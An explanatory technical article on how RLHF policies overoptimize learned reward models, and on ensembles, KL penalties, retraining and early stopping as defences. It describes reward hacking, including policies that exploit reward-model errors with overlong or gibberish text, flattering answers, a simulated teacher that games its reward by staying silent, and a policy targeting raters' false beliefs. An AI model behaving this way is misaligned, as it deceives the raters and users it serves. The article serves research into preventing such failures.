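# Reward-model ensembles, KL penalties and early stopping as defences against overoptimizing learned approval

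## What is learned approval, and how can training exploit it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks such as summarizing a post or giving advice, where nobody can write down a formula for a good result but people can tell which of two attempts they like better. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers gather a limited number and train a second network, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the language model's answers during training. Its scores are learned approval, which is an estimate, based on examples, of how much human raters would approve of an answer.

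The reward model's estimate of human approval has errors, and training that reinforces high-scoring answers also reinforces those that score well because of the errors. If training goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model does get better at producing high scores, even on new prompts, but the scores no longer track what people wanted.

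The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The reference policy is the model from which training starts, usually one that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model usually learns from raters' choices between two answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of the method to language models, gathered several summaries of each of a set of Reddit posts. Some came from the current policy, some from the initial policy, and some were the original reference summaries. Raters picked the better summary in each pair. Other projects ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, though developers often reduce the reply to a plain "A over B" before training on it. As Lambert points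 out, the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. To connect these numbers to the raters' choices, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

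P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference counts, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would also give 0.82. A score therefore has meaning only in relation to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example above, the loss is about 0.20 if the rater picked A and about 1.70 if the rater picked B. In the second case, the update pushes B's score up relative to A's.

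*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models of three sizes on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested them on comparisons held back from training. The models matched the raters' choice between 66% and 71% of the time, depending on size, and a much larger model kept for evaluation reached 79.5%. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the shortfall presumably comes from disagreement among raters, which no reward model could predict. Even so, these models are a rough measure of approval to train against.

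### Training and filtering with the score

In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In the basic scheme, no human looks at these answers, although some developers pause to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model.

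Best-of-n is simpler and does not change the policy's weights. For each prompt, it samples n answers from the policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. The whole procedure can be treated as a new policy, which is identical to the original when n = 1 and gives high-scoring answers more often as n grows.

Either way, only the score affects the outcome, so an answer that scores high because of a flaw in the reward model is reinforced as much as one that scores equally high because it is good. The flaws also tend to matter more as training goes on. In the setup of *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward model learns from comparisons in which both answers come from the reference policy. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score answers less and less like the ones it learned from. Eisenstein and colleagues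 note that in practice the comparisons generally come from a source other than the reference policy, in which case the mismatch exists from the first step.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

To say how much a policy has changed, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For every possible answer y, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy, and then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the policy's own probability:

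KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y) × log( policy(y) / reference(y) ).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each with probability 0.5, and after training the policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The KL divergence is then

0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

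If the policy had not changed, the result would be zero. The quantity is not a true distance, although people often call it "KL distance", because swapping the two distributions in this example gives 0.511 instead of 0.368. It also depends heavily on where the policy started. If the reference policy had given A a probability of only 0.01, the same final policy would be 3.82 nats away, about ten times as far. Making a rare answer common increases the KL divergence much more than making a common answer somewhat more common. For real text nobody can sum over all possible answers, so developers sample answers from the policy and average the difference between their log probabilities under the policy and under the reference policy.

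For best-of-n there is a shortcut. The standard value is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n,

which comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The derivation is short. Rank all answers by score, and let u be the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score below a given one. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n × u^(n−1), which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, or log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, and the formula follows.

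The derivation of the best-of-n KL formula assumes that no single answer has a noticeable share of the probability. Many papers treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-4 returns the worse answer only when all four draws produce it, which has probability 1/16. The true KL divergence is then 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, the true value never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, but the formula's value grows without limit. The two values are nearly equal when n² times the probability of the likeliest answer is far below 1, which is often true for a paragraph of free text but never for a yes-or-no answer.

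### Two gaps between the score and a good answer

A high score can be wrong for two quite different reasons. Write r for the reward model's score of an answer, a for the score that would match the raters' actual approval, and v for how true or good the answer really is, all on one scale. Then

r = v + (a − v) + (r − a).

The term r − a is reward-model error, the amount by which the reward model mispredicts the raters' approval. The term a − v is the gap between what raters approve of and what is good. It includes rater error, where raters approve of a worse answer because they believe something false about it.

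Answer length is the standard example of reward-model error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a case in which longer answers are always better within the training comparisons. The reward model learns that longer is better without limit, and training then produces answers far beyond the length at which extra words help. The same researchers had seen this in practice, with trained policies writing very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. Raters would mark such answers down, so new comparisons that include them can correct the reward model.

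In one example of rater error, someone asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together. One answer is fluent and confident, but falsely says there is no known interaction. The other is hedged, but correctly warns of a risk. A rater with no medical training and two minutes to spare may well believe the first answer and choose it. A reward model that predicts this rater perfectly will give the false answer the higher score. Here r − a is zero because the error is in the rater's judgment, not in the reward model's prediction of it, so training on more comparisons from the same raters would not fix it.

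Gao and colleagues make the same distinction and cite an example from earlier work, a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so. They acknowledge that their experiments don't capture this gap. Those experiments, like many after them, compare the proxy reward (the score that training maximizes) with a gold reward from a larger reward model that stands in for the raters. This setup can reveal where the proxy departs from the gold reward, but not where the raters themselves are wrong.

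In real cases, it is not always easy to tell whether the fault lies in the reward model or the raters. Lambert lists wordiness among the biases in human preference data, so some of the drift towards long answers may come from the raters. Raters can also favour a worse answer without being deceived about any fact. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it so flattering that it replied with admiration when a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. According to Lambert, preference data that give too much weight to support and confidence, and too little to accuracy, can reinforce such behaviour. The practical test is to show the raters the suspect answer. If they reject it, the fault lies in the reward model, but if they approve of a worse answer, predicting their approval more accurately will not help.

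### Blind selection and targeting rater beliefs

The false answer about the medicines could become common in two ways. One is blind selection, in which training reinforces whatever scored well. Confident answers received more reward than hedged ones, so the policy gives more confident answers, including false ones. It does this without any representation of the raters, what they can check, or why its answers scored well.

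The alternative is targeting rater beliefs, where the policy predicts what the raters will believe and chooses its answers on that basis, whether or not the answers are true. It gives the false answer about the medicines because it predicts that this rater will accept it. The text may be identical in both cases, and if it is, the score will be too. But the process that produced the text differs, and so do the answers the policy would give to other questions or to better-informed raters.

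### The kinds of Goodhart's law

Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, in its popular wording "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divide it into kinds according to how the measure fails, and three of these matter here. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, so the top scorers are on average less good than their scores suggest. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region unlike the one where people observed the measure and the goal to agree, and there the relation breaks down. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals causes the breakdown. (Their remaining kind, causal Goodhart, concerns interventions that raise the measure without affecting the goal.)

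The regressional kind is relatively mild. Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If both have a mean of zero, the expected true reward is the proxy reward multiplied by Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected true reward of 2, so raising the proxy reward still helps on average. Something else has to go wrong for the true reward to fall as the proxy rises. They attribute the falls in their own experiments mainly to the extremal kind, and judged their models too weak for the adversarial kind, in which the policy actively manipulates the measure. Targeting raters' beliefs is adversarial in this sense, because the measure it manipulates is the raters' judgement.

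Developers have three common defences against overoptimization. An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, so that a mistake by one model counts for less. A KL penalty, which Lambert describes as the most popular such restraint as of 2026, subtracts from the reward β times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference policy, and a larger β keeps the two closer together. Early stopping ends the run before quality starts to fall as the proxy reward rises, which requires a measure of quality other than the proxy reward.

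## How does overoptimization grow during training, and can one stop in time?

Early stopping works only if developers know roughly where quality begins to fall. Finding that point with human raters is expensive because answers from neighbouring stages of training differ so little. Measuring how often raters prefer one stage's answers to another's, with a margin of error of two percentage points, takes about 2,400 comparisons. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a gold reward model instead of people.

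### A model in place of the raters

Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained models to follow instructions. They sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score. Nearly all the PPO runs had no KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the reference policy averaged zero.

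The gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. This smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n returned "A sponge" with 10 draws. With 100 draws it returned an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a negative gold score. With 30,000 it returned one about a pothole. The gold score is itself only a larger model's estimate of how good an answer is, and it rated the pothole answer above the sponge (0.55 against 0.48).

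### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a reason for using the square root. A small change to the policy usually alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change. It alters the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size, because the divergence is at its minimum when the policy matches the reference. Early in training, the reward should therefore grow linearly with d.

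The curves that fitted the gold reward were

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d).

Here a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The reinforcement learning curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, so it cannot be right at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

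The best stopping point is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, which is zero at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, it is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. Substituting these values into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | a/2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/4b | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
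| Gold reward back to zero at d = | a/b | e^(a/b) |

With invented best-of-n values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. That is about 1,400 draws by the standard formula for best-of-n, but 12 draws give a gold reward of 0.94, three quarters of the maximum. The gain would disappear completely at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws.

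With a = 1 and b = 0.4, also invented values, the gold reward in reinforcement learning peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.48, or 20 nats. If b were 0.3, the peak would be at 106 nats. The same 25% cut in b moves the best-of-n peak only from 6.25 to 11.1 nats. A modest error in estimating b can therefore put the predicted stopping point for a reinforcement learning run very far from the right place.

The curve is fairly flat near its peak. For any values of a and b, a reinforcement learning run that stops at half the optimal d gets 85% of the peak gold reward, while one that continues to twice the optimal d gets 61%. If developers are unsure where the peak is, stopping too early is therefore safer than stopping too late.

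### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were more robust to optimization. As the proxy grew, the coefficient b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, while the coefficient a barely changed in the reinforcement learning runs. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as much data helped more than training four times on the same data, which gave no improvement.

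Gao and colleagues compared policies of only two sizes, and size mattered less than they expected. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

Any safe limit on KL divergence depends on the optimization method. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach peak gold reward and to decline from it. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead.

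Gao and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty. Runs with a larger penalty settled at a smaller KL divergence, but at any given divergence the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping an ordinary run earlier. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

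### What can tell a developer to stop?

Developers cannot tell from the proxy reward when to stop. In best-of-n, drawing one more answer never lowers the highest score, and reinforcement learning trains the model to raise it. The training loss is not much more useful. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping rules in a simulated computing platform, where 60% of the RLHF runs peaked and then declined while the rest kept improving. A rule that stopped runs when the loss levelled off caught 38% of the declining runs but also stopped 25% of the healthy ones. Stopping after two successive falls in a separate evaluation score caught 99% of the declining runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. With a threshold of one fall, the rule risked reacting to noise, and with four or more it almost never triggered. However, the researchers generated all these curves and used an evaluation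 score that followed true quality apart from some noise, whereas a real developer would first have to find such a score.

One possible signal for when to stop is the score from a reward model that plays no part in training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed closely at first, but later in training the held-out model's score was lower. Larger reward models were more robust.

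The sign to stop is a fall in the held-out score, rather than a gap between the two scores, because selecting for noise opens a gap even while the answers are still improving. A drawback of the method is that each model is trained on only half the data, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on less data are easier to overoptimize. If the two models make the same mistakes, the held-out score will also rise along with the proxy.

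Fresh human labels avoid that last problem. The same researchers asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training. The policies improved substantially, but the crowdworkers' ratings did not match the reward models' predictions. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead describes an automatic detector that stopped runs when it found signs that the policy was exploiting the reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy and GPT-4 as the judge, this gave better results than the same reward model without early stopping, and better results than adding a KL penalty.

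Even a reliable fall in quality justifies stopping only if quality would not recover later. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem to argue that, as n grows, the expected true reward of best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This would make the best n easy to search for, and they offer an algorithm that finds it using a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards.

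The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score falls between the 60th and 80th percentiles or in the top 1%, and worthless otherwise. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer is then 21% with one draw, 33% with three, 20% with ten and almost 100% with a thousand, so the curve changes direction twice. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion holds if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

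In other cases there is no peak to wait for. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyzes a model small enough to compute exactly. The true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 when the proxy overrated rare, bad outputs. When the proxy's largest error was on an output that was already common, the true reward fell from the start, so the best time to stop was before training began.

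### A stopping rule based on a bound

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop training that requires no new judgements during the run, only a limit on how wrong the proxy can be. The paper represents a policy as a list of numbers that record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Each list is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. The total reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, so each reward function corresponds to the direction in this space that raises the reward fastest.

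The proxy reward and the true reward are then two directions with an angle between them. Steepest-ascent training first moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can't go further in that direction. It then moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

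An invented two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose a policy is a point (x, y), where x is at most 1 and y is at most 3. The proxy reward is x + y and the true reward is x − 0.5y, so the directions in which they increase fastest are about 72 degrees apart. Training first moves the policy diagonally from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the true reward rises from 0 to 0.5. Since x can't increase further, training then moves the policy straight up to (1, 3). During this second stage, the proxy reward doubles from 2 to 4, but the true reward falls from 0.5 to −0.5.

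The stopping rule tracks how much the proxy reward rises per unit of movement. This rate is highest while the policy can move freely and drops when it has to slide along a face. The developer supplies an angle θ, the largest that might separate the proxy from the true reward, and stops when the rate falls below sin θ times its maximum. Beyond that point, at least one reward function within θ of the proxy would start to fall. In the example, the rate along the edge is 71% of the maximum, below the 95% threshold for an angle of 72 degrees, so the rule stops training at the peak, (1, 1). A developer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 30 degrees would set the threshold at 50% and continue to the bottom.

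Karwowski and colleagues tested this in toy environments such as small grids and branching trees, with 30,400 combinations of environment, settings and reward functions. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of them. With a correct θ, the rule prevented every one of these falls, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. This is because it stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if the actual one would keep rising. In the other four fifths of cases, optimizing the proxy all the way did no harm, so stopping early could only lose reward.

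Applying the rule to a language model would be hard. The list of numbers would need an entry for every possible answer. Such lists can be estimated from samples, but Karwowski and colleagues note that this may be resource-intensive and noisy. The developer also needs a value for θ, which they suggest estimating from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. This brings back some of the work that the rule was meant to avoid.

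### Retraining the reward model along the way

Instead of stopping for good, developers can pause, collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. The new comparisons cover the high-scoring answers that the old reward model had learned least about. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes mixing new comparisons with old ones and training new reward models and policies in each round. To check that the benefit didn't come only from having more data, the researchers compared two training runs with the same settings and amount of data. One used about 44,000 of the original comparisons. The other used an even mixture that included comparisons of answers from later policies, and crowdworkers clearly preferred its result.

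Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate what retraining should be worth. Suppose a run covers a total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. Each round covers d/k and earns (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

R = d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k,

so the gain from retraining is b·d·log k. With the invented a = 1 and b = 0.4, four rounds that end at d = 4.48 would bring a gold reward of 4.28, against 1.79 for a single round. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from one round to two is worth as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

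Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment with small open models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. After a single round, policies that diverged by more than about 200 nats fell to negative gold scores. After four rounds with retraining, gold scores stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones.

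Gao and colleagues treat each round as continuing from the last in their estimate, but Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by restarting each round from the original reference policy. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds even though the reward model was new. A developer who overshoots the peak is therefore better off going back to an earlier checkpoint than trying to repair the policy with more training.

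One can also update the reward model without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reweights the old comparisons to reflect the answers that the current policy tends to give, then retrains the reward model on them. This led to better policies in its experiments. But reweighting only changes how much each existing comparison counts, so it adds no information about an exploit that appears in none of the compared answers.

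### What later scaling work changed

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), don't use a separate reward model. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities serves as an implicit reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging quality. Quality still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. In runs with a loose limit on the divergence, quality often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

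Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these results well, but a best-of-n curve fitted about equally well, so the exact shape remains open. Policy size also mattered more than in the earlier experiments. A model with 1 billion parameters overoptimized almost immediately, while one with 6.9 billion overoptimized much less. This may be because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy showed much relation to answer quality, so DPO, too, needs an outside signal for when to stop.

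Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization. Later results make that look doubtful, at least for reward models that judge answers by generating text. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some judges to reason before giving a verdict and others to answer directly. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger gold judge on a fixed set of stories, but policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a policy trained with the same base model as its judge, but without any judge training, was rated higher, at 542. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning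 may not be the cause. But a developer cannot determine a safe stopping point from a judge's accuracy on a fixed test.

How far a given amount of preference data can carry optimization is the subject of a theory by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They model the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, and any one prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. However the developer uses the data, the expected gain over the reference policy is at most

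σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term in the minimum comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of m normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log m) above the average. Once K exceeds log(2pM), a larger KL budget cannot raise the ceiling. If p is 0.01 (an invented figure), this limit is about 5.3 nats for 10,000 comparisons and about 7.6 for 100,000. Ten times as much data therefore adds only 2.3 nats and raises the ceiling by about 20%.

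To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The peak gold reward under best-of-n grew with the square root of log M, as predicted, and this explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well for that proxy, but growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted far worse. In these experiments, they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and they leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

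## What does a KL penalty do to the trained policy?

With a KL penalty, training looks for the policy that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The weight β sets how much extra reward justifies each extra unit of distance from the reference policy. At β = 0.5, moving one more nat away improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.5. For any single prompt, this objective has an exact solution, which shows which answers the penalty suppresses and which it allows.

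### The penalized optimum

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y, π₀(y) for its probability under the reference policy, and r(y) for its score. The objective is then

Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

Since r(y) equals β × log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β × Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / [π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The term in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all answers. Call its actual sum Z and divide by it:

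π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Replacing the bracket with Z × π*(y) turns the objective into

β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy does not affect β × log Z, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence from π* is zero, which happens only when π and π* are identical. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar short proof.

So the optimum takes each answer's reference probability, multiplies it by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. When one compares two answers, Z cancels:

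π*(A) / π*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β ).

If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and A scores 1.5 points higher, A ends up with 82% of the probability at β = 1 and 95% at β = 0.5. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless one also knows the scale of the reward model's scores.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. Bayesian updating multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, then rescales the results. Here the reference policy is the prior, exp(reward/β) acts as the likelihood, and the trained policy is the posterior.

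Suppose the score is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is inoffensive, and β = 1. The reference policy gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. A has a 20% chance of being inoffensive, and B has a 90% chance. Multiplying each answer's two probabilities gives 0.12 for A and 0.36 for B, which rescale to 25% and 75%. These are the probabilities of A and B given that the reference policy's answer was inoffensive. Lowering β to 0.5 squares the likelihoods, as if the same evidence had been observed twice, and A falls to 7%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accordingly describes training with a strong penalty as a modest update.

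Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward model, and they credit the penalty with keeping answers fluent and varied. They also note that the Bayesian reading does not explain why reward grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, and that it offers little help in choosing β. The Bayesian reading also does not make the reward more accurate, since a reward model's mistakes enter the formula as if they were evidence.

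### What a rare answer costs

If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, multiplying by exp(reward/β) leaves it at zero. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, 2024) count this as an advantage of KL divergence over some other measures of distance. But the guarantee rarely applies to language models, because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually give every token some probability. Whole texts can be astronomically unlikely, however, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

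Penalized training therefore mostly changes how often answers appear. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, found this in an image generator trained with a small KL penalty. In 128 attempts at each of 398 prompts, the trained model solved 20 that the original never solved. With 1,024 attempts at each of those 20, the original solved half.

The rarer an answer is under the reference policy, the larger the penalty for moving all the probability onto it. If its reference probability is p, doing so gives a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats, which is multiplied by β to get the penalty in units of reward. For a one-in-a-million answer, the divergence is 13.8 nats. Suppose such an answer exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 5 points more than the other answers, which all score the same.

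| β | Factor exp(5/β) | Exploit's share of answers | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 17.3 million | 95% | 12.8 |

The exploit reaches half of all answers at β = 5/13.8, or 0.36. A developer who lowered β from 0.5 to 0.3 to make the model slightly more helpful would go from seeing the exploit once in 46 answers to seeing it in almost all of them. These figures assume perfect optimization. A real training run reinforces only the answers it samples, and it may never sample an exploit this rare.

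Cohen and colleagues found a similar all-or-nothing effect when they trained a model to play a teacher, whose reward rose with how positive a simulated student's replies were. Once the policy found a strategy with high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything. They switched to a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up much of the budget. After that, the reference model assigned silence a higher probability, so staying silent used very little more.

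The KL penalty does not depend on how harmful an answer is. Suppose the reference policy answers the question about combining two medicines with the false reassurance 10% of the time and the correct warning otherwise. If the reward model scores the false answer just 1 point higher, its share rises to 45% at β = 0.5. The one-in-a-million exploit has a 5-point advantage but reaches only 2% at the same β.

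The KL penalty discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference policy, but it does little to stop the trained policy from dropping valid ones. If the reference policy solves a problem by two methods equally often and the trained policy uses only one of them, the KL divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) traces a loss of accuracy on competition mathematics to this kind of narrowing.

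### Gibberish, and how the penalty blocks it

The penalty works best against text that the reference policy would practically never write. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained language models without a KL penalty to find high-scoring text outside natural language. On one reward model, which had ranked first on a public benchmark of such models, the most successful gibberish averaged 43.8 points, against 17.5 for GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. All 800 samples outscored the GPT-5 answer to their prompt. Random gibberish averaged only −3.4, so optimization was needed to find the patterns that the reward model overrated.

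The experiment did not include a run with a KL penalty, but the formula gives an idea of the effect it would have. Suppose the reference policy would write a given page of gibberish with probability e^−5,000 (an invented figure). An advantage of 26 points can outweigh that only if β is below 26/5,000, or about 0.005. At β = 0.05, the advantage multiplies the probability by e^520, which leaves it at about e^−4,480. Repetitive gibberish would incur a smaller penalty, because a language model soon assigns high probability to the repetition, as it did with the teacher's silence.

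### How the penalty magnifies or limits reward error

An exploit is an extreme case of something that happens to every answer the reward model misjudges. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, compare the penalized optimum under a proxy reward with the one under the gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus an error, then

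exp(proxy/β) = exp(gold/β) × exp(error/β).

Training on the proxy produces the same policy as training on the gold reward, except that each answer's probability is multiplied by exp(error/β) before rescaling. An overestimate of 1 point gives a factor of 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and 22,026 at β = 0.1. An error that is the same for every answer has no effect, because rescaling removes it.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the gap in gold reward between the two policies grows exponentially with the reward error and with 1/β. This can hold only over a limited range, because the gap cannot exceed the difference between the best and worst gold rewards. Suppose the exploit in the table is 1 point worse than the other answers by the gold reward. The gap is then 0.00015 at β = 1, 0.02 at β = 0.5 and 0.95 at β = 0.3, and lowering β further cannot raise it above 1. The steep part of this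 curve matters more to a developer than its maximum, because a small change in β there can take the gap from negligible to nearly as large as possible.

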